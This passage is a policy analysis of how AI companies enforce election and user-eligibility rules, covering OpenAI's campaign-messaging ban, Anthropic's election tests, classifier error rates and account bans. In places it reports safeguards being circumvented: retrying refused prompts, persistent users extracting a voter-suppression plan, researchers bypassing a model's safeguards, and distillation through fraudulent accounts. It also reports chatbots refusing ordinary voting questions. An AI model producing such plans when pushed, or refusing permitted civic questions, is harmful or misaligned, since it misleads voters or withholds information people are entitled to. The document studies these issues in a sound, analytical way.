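But OpenAI still has to read each message to recognize advocacy, and a single request often doesn't show how many people the message is for. Someone who asks for "a short message about why Dana supports the library" could be writing to one friend or to a mailing list. A company that guesses from the wording will either block people who are writing to friends or let through campaigns that don't mention how many recipients they have.

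OpenAI's rule is probably easiest to apply when a campaign connects ChatGPT to a mailing system or asks for hundreds of versions in one session, because the scale is then visible from the pattern of use. Campaigns often produce tailored messages in these ways, and the argument from scale is also strongest for those messages. A ban limited to tailored messages would have burdened honest campaigns less than OpenAI's current rule, and it would still have covered the use that Anthropic now permits.

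### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have stricter rules for political ads in Europe than for political writing with their AI models. Klyman found that neither company's AI policy prohibited campaigning in 2024. In June 2026 Bernard reported that Google's election page relied on rules against deception in search, in advertising and on YouTube, and described no specific safeguards against deceptive material made with its Gemini models. Meta's election statement covered labels on AI-generated ads and efforts to disrupt influence campaigns. It had no information on safeguards for its own AI models, although the licence for its downloadable Llama models prohibits using them to create disinformation.

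xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policy, and according to a newspaper report that Bernard cites, its chatbot readily endorsed candidates. Among the smaller companies, Perplexity still prohibited use for political campaigns. A volunteer whom ChatGPT turns away therefore has several other places to ask for the same text, and so does a swindler.

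## Has OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging been enforced?

OpenAI forbids mass campaign messages, but ChatGPT has often written them on request. In 2023, 2024 and 2026, testers asked it for political messages aimed at particular groups of voters, and each time it wrote at least some of them. OpenAI has, however, enforced the ban against two companies that offered political products built on its models.

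### Two interventions and two tests, 2023–2024

OpenAI's first known intervention concerned lobbying. FiscalNote, a Washington company, sold VoterVoice, which helps well-funded interests send elected officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages about legislation. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, the dispute arose from how FiscalNote described VoterVoice and a related product, SmartCheck. OpenAI had no objection to SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, including subject lines and the number of links. Because the dispute started with FiscalNote's own description, it is little evidence of whether OpenAI could have detected a company that said nothing about its product.

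OpenAI told Semafor in April 2023 that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text related to campaigns or lobbying. That August, Washington Post reporters asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and an argument to win over a city dweller in their 20s for Biden. ChatGPT answered both requests immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The planned classifier might not have caught either one, since neither asked for a large volume of text. But OpenAI's rules at the time also banned campaign material aimed at demographic groups, and a single message can break that rule.

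In January 2024 OpenAI barred a start-up called Delphi from its platform. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but can't coordinate its spending with the campaign. The violation was easy to find because the chatbot was public and named after the candidate. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. If it did, barring Delphi only changed which model the chatbot ran on.

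In 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. Its staff produced personalized campaign ads in about five minutes, and Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* concludes that OpenAI did not appear to enforce its policy.

### The Washington Post's tests in 2026

The Post returned to the subject in September 2026 with *ChatGPT bans campaigns from using AI to make ads. They're doing it anyway*, an investigation quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). In late July and early August, Post reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they entered the same prompt in the week of publication, ChatGPT refused to write messages aimed at a demographic group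 such as mothers but offered "general campaign fundraising language".

That refusal doesn't match OpenAI's policy very well, because a campaign would still break the rule if it accepted the general language offered and sent it to 4,000 people.

OpenAI may have tightened its enforcement in the weeks between the two attempts. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, so the Post's questions could have prompted any change, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

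A change of policy is a less likely explanation for the Post's other result. ChatGPT wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the same prompt later the same day. At least one of those answers was wrong because the prompt was identical, though either could be defended, since the prompt doesn't show how many people would get the email. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, which can cause this inconsistency. The randomness also makes refusals easy to get around. If ChatGPT refused a prompt half the time, and each attempt were independent, a campaign that tried up to three times would get its email in seven cases out of eight.

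All of these tests involved a few messages at a time. They show that ChatGPT often fails to refuse, but a provider can also enforce a ban later by reviewing an account's history and closing the account. None of the testers asked for thousands of messages to see whether OpenAI would notice, although its ban is mainly meant to prevent use on that scale.

### What campaign-finance filings can show

The Post also searched the spending reports that American campaigns must file and found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the 2026 election cycle. Two of them said they had used it for advertising. A third disclosed using AI to draft and personalize messages or to create synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

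Only the two declared cases point to a violation. The other 37 may have been within the rules, because OpenAI allows internal campaign work and "everyday writing". The two declarations are not conclusive either, because they are brief and "advertising" could include brainstorming slogans, which the rules allow.

About 30 parties and political action committees also reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee paid the most, roughly $9,700. The size of a payment is weak evidence of how a campaign used the product, because an office that only summarizes polls might spend thousands of dollars on subscriptions, while generating thousands of short fundraising texts can cost a few dollars. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, but allowed Google's Gemini for coding and data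 analysis. That explains why Democrats are absent from the top of the list.

The filings also miss a lot of use. Thirty-nine is a small number for a year when every House seat and about a third of Senate seats were up for election. The filings don't show use by volunteers with free accounts or staff members with personal subscriptions. If a consultant writes the emails, the campaign reports paying the consultant, not the consultant's software bill. Political consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, said that people mostly use it for emails, ad copy and scripts but won't say so publicly.

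Even without OpenAI's ban, campaigns would have a reason to hide that they use ChatGPT, because studies have found that voters are less likely to trust a message if they know AI wrote it. A campaign that wants to hide its use of ChatGPT from voters will probably hide it from OpenAI as well.

### What campaign professionals say they do

Surveys can reveal some of this undeclared use. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members online in March 2026. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 74% used ChatGPT. Most firms paid for AI tools, usually through individual subscriptions.

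When the survey asked how AI had helped them most, consultants usually named internal work such as drafting proposals, summarizing research and brainstorming. But at least a fifth named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals. The share who broke OpenAI's rules could be lower, since many consultants also used Gemini or Claude, and Anthropic's rules allow honest campaign emails. It could also be higher, because a consultant might write fundraising texts with ChatGPT every day and still find it more useful for research.

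A smaller survey in May had similar results. Anchor Change, a technology policy consultancy, questioned 68 campaign professionals and found that 59% used AI for drafting, 22% for voter targeting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. Among those who used AI for material that voters see, only 12% always disclosed it.

The AAPC survey put ChatGPT's popularity among Democrats at 77%, while the Anchor Change survey put it at 43%. Both samples are too small to give a good estimate of how many campaigns use OpenAI's tools to write to voters.

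The AAPC also asked its members which uses of AI they considered ethical. Ninety-one percent thought it unethical to invent testimonials from "typical supporters" without disclosing it, but 80% approved of using AI to work out which digital ads best persuade voters or raise money. Consultants seem to share the objection to deception that underlies Anthropic's rules, but most see little wrong with using AI to make honest persuasion more effective. This matters for OpenAI's ban, which is hard to enforce and so depends on people agreeing with it.

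### The $187 million in AI-generated ads

Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), who credits the figure to the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had published lower totals earlier in the campaign. In May it had identified 33 ads, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) raised the count to 164 by early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and at least $137 million by mid-October.

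To find these ads, the project searched for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and had its staff look for AI-made visuals. It considers its totals an undercount, because viewers often can't tell whether an ad used AI and federal law doesn't require a disclaimer. As of September, 69% of the ads it had found had no disclaimer.

These totals are estimates of what advertisers paid to show the ads, not what they paid AI companies. They cover ads made with any company's AI tools, including ads in which AI did only part of the work. They also give the most weight to a few expensive videos. Spending on the 220 ads in the October count averaged more than $600,000 per ad, while 4,000 personalized fundraising texts would add nothing to the total.

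AI-made ads were still a small part of the campaign. Political ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If that figure and the one for AI-generated ads cover roughly the same kinds of advertising, AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of the total.

AI-made political ads became common even though OpenAI banned campaigning with its tools in both 2024 and 2026. But the ban doesn't cover ads made with other companies' video generators, and it may have kept OpenAI's own tools out of most AI-made political ads.

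### What OpenAI did during the midterms

OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since 2024, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. Shortly before the vote, the company also set up a team to monitor its products. Parks (2026) described the team's job in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* as preventing the models from going rogue and users from violating the company's terms. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) calls the team the Election Operations Center and reports that it would monitor misinformation and support voters.

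Such a monitoring team could have enforced the campaign ban, since it is part of OpenAI's terms. But a team that starts work in the last days of October is late for campaigns that have been writing to voters since the spring.

OpenAI's account removals are better documented, but they mostly concern a different rule. In June and August, the company reported banning the Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and a group of Russian accounts. *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported further removals in October. These accounts were part of covert foreign operations, which Anthropic's rules against deception would also have prohibited. The removals show that OpenAI can investigate and close groups of accounts, but not that it stops American campaigns from sending honest messages in bulk.

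### Does the ban depend on honesty?

The ban may work only on people who are honest about what they are doing. A campaign that asks for "fundraising texts for mothers" may be refused, but probably wouldn't be if it asked for a friendly note about childcare. Campaigns that obey the policy give up a useful tool that their less scrupulous opponents keep. The Post's tests and the consultants' accounts both fit this interpretation well.

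The other reading is that a campaign can easily get a few messages out of ChatGPT, but a large automated operation risks losing its account. Anchor Change describes one such system being built by Democratic-aligned developers. A canvasser records a voice memo after knocking on a door, and an AI agent transcribes it, notes which issues the voter raised, drafts a follow-up text in the candidate's voice and places it in the campaign's texting software. A company that sold this to hundreds of campaigns would have to advertise, as FiscalNote and Delphi did, and send OpenAI a steady stream of obviously political requests from a business account. If OpenAI closed the account in October, the company's customers would lose the service when they needed it most. A cautious company might avoid OpenAI's models for that reason, and its decision would not appear in a list of closed accounts.

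This second argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. FiscalNote and Delphi are old cases, and neither company was hiding. The added burden may also be small, because the company could build its product on Claude or on a model it runs itself, and writing a good fundraising text doesn't require the most capable model. The ban would be a much greater burden if most other providers had the same rule.

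For individual users, then, the first reading is much better supported. For large operations nobody outside OpenAI has good evidence either way, but several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | If the ban depends on honesty | If it deters large operations |
|---|---|---|
| A test account asks for thousands of tailored messages for an invented candidate | It gets them all | OpenAI stops it partway |
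| Campaign software companies say which models they use | They choose OpenAI's as often as similar companies outside politics | They avoid OpenAI's and give the ban as a reason |
| OpenAI publishes its account closures under the campaign ban | Most follow complaints or press reports | Most are high-volume accounts that OpenAI found itself |

Researchers testing the ban with an account that requests campaign messages would need a control, such as a second account that requests the same number of messages for an invented bakery, because OpenAI might stop both accounts for sending too many requests. They would also need OpenAI's permission, since the test itself would break the ban. A low number of account closures could mean either that OpenAI rarely looks for violations or that large operations stay away.

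Researchers could begin studying AI-made ads without waiting for OpenAI to publish anything. The Wesleyan Media Project already has a list of these ads. Checking their images for OpenAI's watermarks would give a minimum count of those made with the company's tools, since editing may have removed some watermarks.

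## How accurately can a provider judge requests and outputs one at a time?

ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for Washington Post reporters and refused the identical request later that day. A company that forbids only deceptive messages has to make similar decisions, often with less evidence, because a deceptive message can look like an honest one. In Anthropic's tests, its models handled single election requests almost perfectly. But very few Claude users break Anthropic's election rules, and when violations are that rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent users.

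### From a refusal to a ban

The model itself is the first safeguard. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards Claude during training for answers that reflect certain values, and adds a system prompt (standing instructions) to every conversation on its consumer app. If someone asks for a false polling date to send to voters, Claude should refuse without help from any other software. Trained refusals therefore add little to the provider's costs, but they aren't always consistent.

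A classifier runs separately from the model, so the provider can adjust it without retraining the model. In some areas, software can match files against known material instead of judging their content. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known material, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Matching can't catch a newly invented lie about an election, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with.

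A provider can also change an answer instead of refusing. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had begun producing cartoon-style pictures when people ask for images that show election interference or might discourage voting. A request for an image of a dumpster full of ballots would probably get a cartoon instead of a realistic news photograph. A newspaper could still use the cartoon to illustrate a story about a rumour. OpenAI's rules against election interference still apply to cartoons.

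This works only when the harm comes from realism. A cartoon that gives the wrong polling date still misleads people, and the volunteer's fundraising text can't be turned into a cartoon. For text, a provider can instead add instructions that steer the model's answer, as Anthropic was already doing in 2024.

Investigators can look beyond a single exchange to whole accounts and groups of accounts. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team for this, and OpenAI has several teams that look for patterns of misuse.

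Finally, the provider can warn, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million account bans for the second half of 2025, and the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they don't show how many people misused Claude in elections.

### Anthropic's election tests

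In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test of 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic education materials. A model responded appropriately if it declined a harmful request or complied with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but one of the 600 prompts.

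Without the legitimate prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The score also depends on the rule. Under OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages, the same answers could score much worse, even though the model would be just as good at telling honest messages from deceptive ones.

Anthropic also simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate public opinion through fake personas, fabricated material or deceptive amplification. The simulated user pursued this goal over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Both models did clearly worse than on single prompts.

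Single prompts are easier to judge than longer conversations because a request for, say, a false rumour about a polling station contains most of the evidence against it. In a longer conversation, a user might ask for a description of a nurse in Ohio, then for posts about her working day, and then for her opinion on a ballot measure. A novelist might ask for the same things. The model has to judge when the character has become a fake voter, and it may have no information about where the posts will be published.

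A long conversation also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it handled each turn correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get through five turns without a mistake about 90% of the time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number or length of the simulated conversations, so readers can't convert its 94% and 90% figures into an error rate per turn.

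Another test examined whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With their training and safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction in practice. A harmful request that the provider misses could therefore do more damage than it would with a weaker model.

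#### What a company's own test can't show

Anthropic chose the prompts, decided which ones were harmful and assessed the answers. It published the data for a separate test of political bias but did not mention releasing the 600 election prompts in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge how difficult they were. Each prompt also had to count as either harmful or legitimate, and the text signed "Dana, volunteer" would be hard to put in either group.

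A model that refuses none of 300 legitimate test prompts may still wrongly refuse some requests in real use. If it wrongly refused 1% of such requests, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing none of the 300.

Test prompts also can't fully represent people who keep trying after a refusal. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.6, eventually produced a plan to discourage Americans from voting.

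*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an outside audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked chatbots more ordinary questions about when, where and how people could vote. Some models refused to answer, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic forbids such questions. Answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time.

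Greene found that the models' answers were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Greene didn't test classifiers, but a classifier could have the same weakness, and a single average would then hide worse results for Spanish speakers. An average could also hide a difference in how often classifiers flag each party's supporters. Anthropic's bias test checks whether Claude engages equally well with prompts from across the political spectrum, and Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. But it tests Claude's answers and doesn't measure how often the classifiers flag each side.

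### Why most alarms can be false

Half the prompts in Anthropic's 600-prompt test were harmful and half were legitimate, but real violations are much rarer. The 0.002% violation rate that Anthropic reported before the midterms is a share of all sampled conversations, not just those about elections, and amounts to about five violations.

If the estimate is right and a provider handles ten million conversations, about 200 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would raise 198 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 50 would be correct.

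Five violations are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the true number in ten million conversations could plausibly be from about 65 to 470. But even at 470, more than 95% of the alarms would be false.

The five conversations may not all have been violations, either. Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Insights, and people probably did not read all 250,000 conversations. If software sorted them and wrongly labelled one in 50,000 as a violation, it would report five violations even if there were none. It could also have missed real ones.

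The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on every subject. A classifier for election deception is unlikely to flag a translated menu, so most of its false alarms should come from conversations about elections, which made up 0.51% of Anthropic's sample, or 51,000 in ten million. The table shows how much difference this makes. In every row, there are 200 violations and the classifier catches 198 of them. The last two rows assume that software has already found all the election conversations.

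| Conversations the classifier examines | Share of innocent ones it flags | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 0.1% | About 10,000 | 2% |
| All 10 million | 0.002% | 200 | 50% |
| The 51,000 about elections | 1% | 508 | 28% |
| The 51,000 about elections | 0.1% | 51 | 80% |

A provider can therefore do much better than one correct alarm in 50 if it first narrows the search. But most of its alarms will be false if it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate election requests, and most will be correct if it wrongly flags 0.1%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is compatible with both rates, so a provider would need to test thousands of legitimate prompts to tell them apart.

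Finding the political conversations is also difficult. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, put politics at about half a percent of American conversations. Anthropic's October figure was 5.75%. Different definitions probably explain most of the difference. The lower figure counts conversations mainly about politics and public records, while the higher one includes any that touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The approaching election may also have contributed, but the April and May analysis found that holding a primary raised a state's share by only about 20%.

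If the classifier examined everything in the broader category and wrongly flagged 0.1% of it, it would raise about 575 false alarms, and only about a quarter of all its alarms would be correct. Facebook had a similar problem with political ads. More than half of the sampled American ads it had detected as political were not political.

The number of false alarms also rises as an election approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the October share. Anthropic says misuse remained rare. If there were still 200 violations in ten million conversations, a 0.1% error rate on election conversations would produce about 500 false alarms instead of 51. A voter whose question is blocked that day has only a few hours to find the answer elsewhere.

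### What to do about a doubtful alarm

A provider could have people review every alarm. At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 alarms would take 500 hours and find 198 violations. Human review would also be too slow to help most users, who expect an answer within seconds.

A second automated check could remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 99% of the true alarms and rejected 99% of the false ones, 198 true alarms and 10,000 false ones would become 196 true and 100 false. That works only if the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to an urgent deadline and a request for money, the volunteer will fail both checks. The provider also has to pay for the second check, but only for conversations the first classifier has flagged.

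The provider could also choose a milder response, such as OpenAI's cartoons. To decide when this makes sense, it can use the cost model, where H is the harm of one harmful use and B is the benefit of one legitimate use. If a flagged request has probability p of being harmful, refusing it prevents an expected harm of pH but gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)B. If H is 100 times B, refusing is better than answering normally whenever p is above about 1%.

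Now suppose that a cartoon prevents 80% of the harm and loses only 20% of the benefit. With the same H and B, the best response depends on p:

| Chance that the request is harmful | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.25% | Answer normally |
| Between about 0.25% and 3.8% | Produce a cartoon |
| Above about 3.8% | Refuse |

An alarm that is correct 2% of the time is in the range where a cartoon is the best response. Without the cartoon option, the provider would have to refuse such requests, and 49 of every 50 people refused would be innocent. A milder response lets a provider act on weak evidence with less damage. These percentages are invented. A provider that relies on cartoons may also have less reason to fix a poor classifier, because the classifier's mistakes attract fewer complaints. Providers can also relax some safeguards for users whose identity they have checked.

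Suspension is much harsher, because a user who loses an account loses every legitimate use of it. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. If most of those reversals corrected mistakes, automated systems or reviewers had wrongly banned many accounts.

But the success rate of appeals isn't the error rate of bans. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed (if each appealed once), and people who had done nothing wrong were probably more likely to appeal. Others may not have thought an appeal was worth the effort, particularly if they could open a new account or use another chatbot. The 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4% of all bans, but the true share of mistaken bans could be higher.

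### When honest and deceptive messages are identical

A better classifier would reduce these errors, but it couldn't separate identical messages from honest and dishonest people. The comments about electricity prices that a Chinese operation wrote with ChatGPT are an example. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, said "the debate existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it.

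Probability theory explains why reading such a comment doesn't help. An alarm is useful when guilty users set it off more often than innocent ones. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 99% of violations and 0.1% of other conversations, so a violation was 990 times as likely to set it off, and a flag raised the odds of a violation from about 1 to 50,000 to about 1 to 50. If honest residents and paid operators are equally likely to write a particular comment, reading it leaves the odds of who wrote it unchanged, however good the reader is.

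Requests can reveal more than finished messages do. In the same Chinese operation, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, according to OpenAI. The abuse was evident from the request. But ChatGPT wrote the comments about electricity, which could serve the operation's purpose without abuse or false claims.

A separate group, probably also from China, asked for cartoons that criticized American technology and trade policy. It specified in its prompts that the cartoons should show Donald Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the group's social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The cartoons alone would have given an investigator much less evidence, because plenty of Americans draw Trump and have no reason to include Xi.

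OpenAI then connected this group to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models, so a classifier on ChatGPT's output couldn't have found them. The evidence came from their behaviour. They repeatedly interacted with accounts that posted the group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted that post had appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

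Several signs like these can outweigh the rarity of such operations. Suppose three signs are each 100 times as common among operators as among honest users. If the signs are independent, together they change the odds that a user is an operator from 1:50,000 to 20:1. In practice, signs often overlap. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so someone there who writes to ChatGPT in Chinese will also need a VPN. Counting the language and the VPN as separate evidence would overstate its strength, and a Chinese dissident could show both signs. The electricity group uploaded work reports, which were much stronger evidence because a dissident would have little reason to write a report about keeping fake accounts active.

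Honest groups can also resemble fake networks. Twenty neighbours who oppose a data center might agree on a message, open new accounts and post the same newspaper article on the same evening. An investigator therefore needs evidence that people are lying about who they are, not just that they are working together.

When OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of Russian accounts in August 2026, it described covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of the people behind them. Under this definition, an operation can be deceptive even if every statement it publishes is true. The Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

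Much of what operators request is even less distinctive than a political comment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests to translate text, modify code or create a website in a "gray zone", because they may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

Account-level judgements also have weaknesses. OpenAI says that an image shared by two Chinese operations was not enough to prove a connection between them. OpenAI also has an interest in this case, because it depends on data centers and the accounts on X were attacking its reputation. Its findings may still be right, and it published screenshots and described its reasoning. But a company that judges speakers by their motives could convince itself that its critics are fake more easily than one that only checks whether their claims are true.

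The person using an account may also not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An investigator who looked only at the name on the account would have blamed the company whose keys were stolen.

The companies' threat reports don't show how often such investigations succeed, because they describe only the operations the companies found. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, not typical ones. An operation that used several accounts carefully enough to avoid detection wouldn't appear in the reports or in the count of suspensions.

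Suspension also leaves an operation's other tools in place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and seldom use only one platform. Some move to a model that no provider can withdraw. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic says it has seen people switch to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement hindered them. Mali's government eventually ran its surveillance platform locally, using other companies' models.

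## Can a provider exclude or admit users by who they are?

A hospital's security engineer and a thief might use the same words to ask an AI model how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's records software. A provider that knew who was asking could help the engineer and refuse the thief. In practice, providers try to sort users by age, by country and ownership, and by profession.

### Minors

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to anyone under 18 by late November. Parents had sued the company over the deaths of teenagers who used the service. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company said it would identify minors by combining its own age-estimation software with checks by outside firms such as Persona.

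OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted version. In January 2026 it began predicting whether an account belonged to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age and the hours it was active. If the account seems to be a minor's, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. OpenAI applies the same limits when it isn't sure, and an adult can lift them by verifying their age through Persona.

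Some minors still get through. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

Other companies estimate age from a face. NIST, the American standards agency, tested six such programs in 2024. On one set of photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. An error of three years matters far more for a student than for a pensioner. The table assumes that estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years.

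| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 19-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 94% | 10% |

A provider that uses face estimation to keep out nearly all 16-year-olds must also turn away nearly all 19-year-olds or ask them for an identity document. Face estimation spares most older adults this check but helps few people close to the age limit avoid it.

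Australia offers early evidence on evasion. Since December 10, 2025, its law has required major social media platforms to keep out under-16s, and the platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. But in a survey that the country's online safety regulator published in March 2026, roughly seven in ten parents whose children had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law said the children still had accounts there. Not all of these cases are evasion, because some children were never asked for proof of age.

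Age limits on a single chatbot may be even easier to escape than those on a social network like Instagram, because a teenager can switch to another company's chatbot and have it do much the same homework without losing touch with friends.

Schools can restrict users by age more easily than AI companies can, because they already know who their students are and how old they are. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported. A district can block chatbots on its own laptops and network without estimating anyone's age, but it can't block them on a student's phone at home. Blocking chatbots also excludes students who would have used them to practise Spanish, along with those who would have had them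 write an essay.

A provider doesn't need to know a user's age if it applies a protective rule to everyone. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content, instructions for hiding self-harm and material that promotes eating disorders, whatever the user's age, so a 16-year-old gains nothing by claiming to be 20. These rules also restrict adults, who lose little when they can't get tips on hiding self-harm but lose more when they are novelists who want help with a sex scene. Universal rules therefore work best for material that is bad for adults too. They can't replace an age limit where the concern is the activity itself, such as a lonely 13-year-old spending every evening with an AI companion.

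### Barred countries and their companies

A phone number and an internet address suggest where a customer is, but they don't show who owns the customer's company. They therefore aren't enough alone to enforce Anthropic's rule against companies more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported places. Anthropic argued that a government such as China's could force these companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever they operate.

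The provider has to trace shareholdings to apply this rule, and public registers may be incomplete. Even with full records, the result can depend on how the provider calculates ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software studio in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the studio, which is below the threshold. But if the provider follows majority control down the chain, the Chinese company controls the studio. The phrase "directly or indirectly" doesn't specify which method to use.

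The threshold is a crude proxy for the risk Anthropic described. On the second reading, it excludes the Berlin studio even if the studio only makes children's games. It also admits a company whose 49% Chinese shareholder has a decisive say in how the business is run.

Intermediaries make it harder for a provider to exclude users by who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through services that resell access. Anthropic said they were using Claude's answers to train their own models, which is known as distillation. Its usage policy forbids unauthorized resale, but resellers whose business depends on breaking its regional restrictions have little reason to comply.

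Anthropic has also tried to make such access less useful. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a change that stops new developer accounts from using one known technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The change doesn't depend on finding out who is behind an account, so it applies to honest developers too, and Anthropic expects it to affect a small number of customers' custom integrations when it reaches existing users.

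#### When the government barred foreigners

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't apply this user-class ban. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

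Checking users' locations would not have shown which of them were foreign nationals, because many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans travel abroad. Many identity documents wouldn't show this either. A driver's licence establishes age but usually not citizenship. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

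The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. So people whom the ban kept from using Fable 5 could still do the same things with weaker models.

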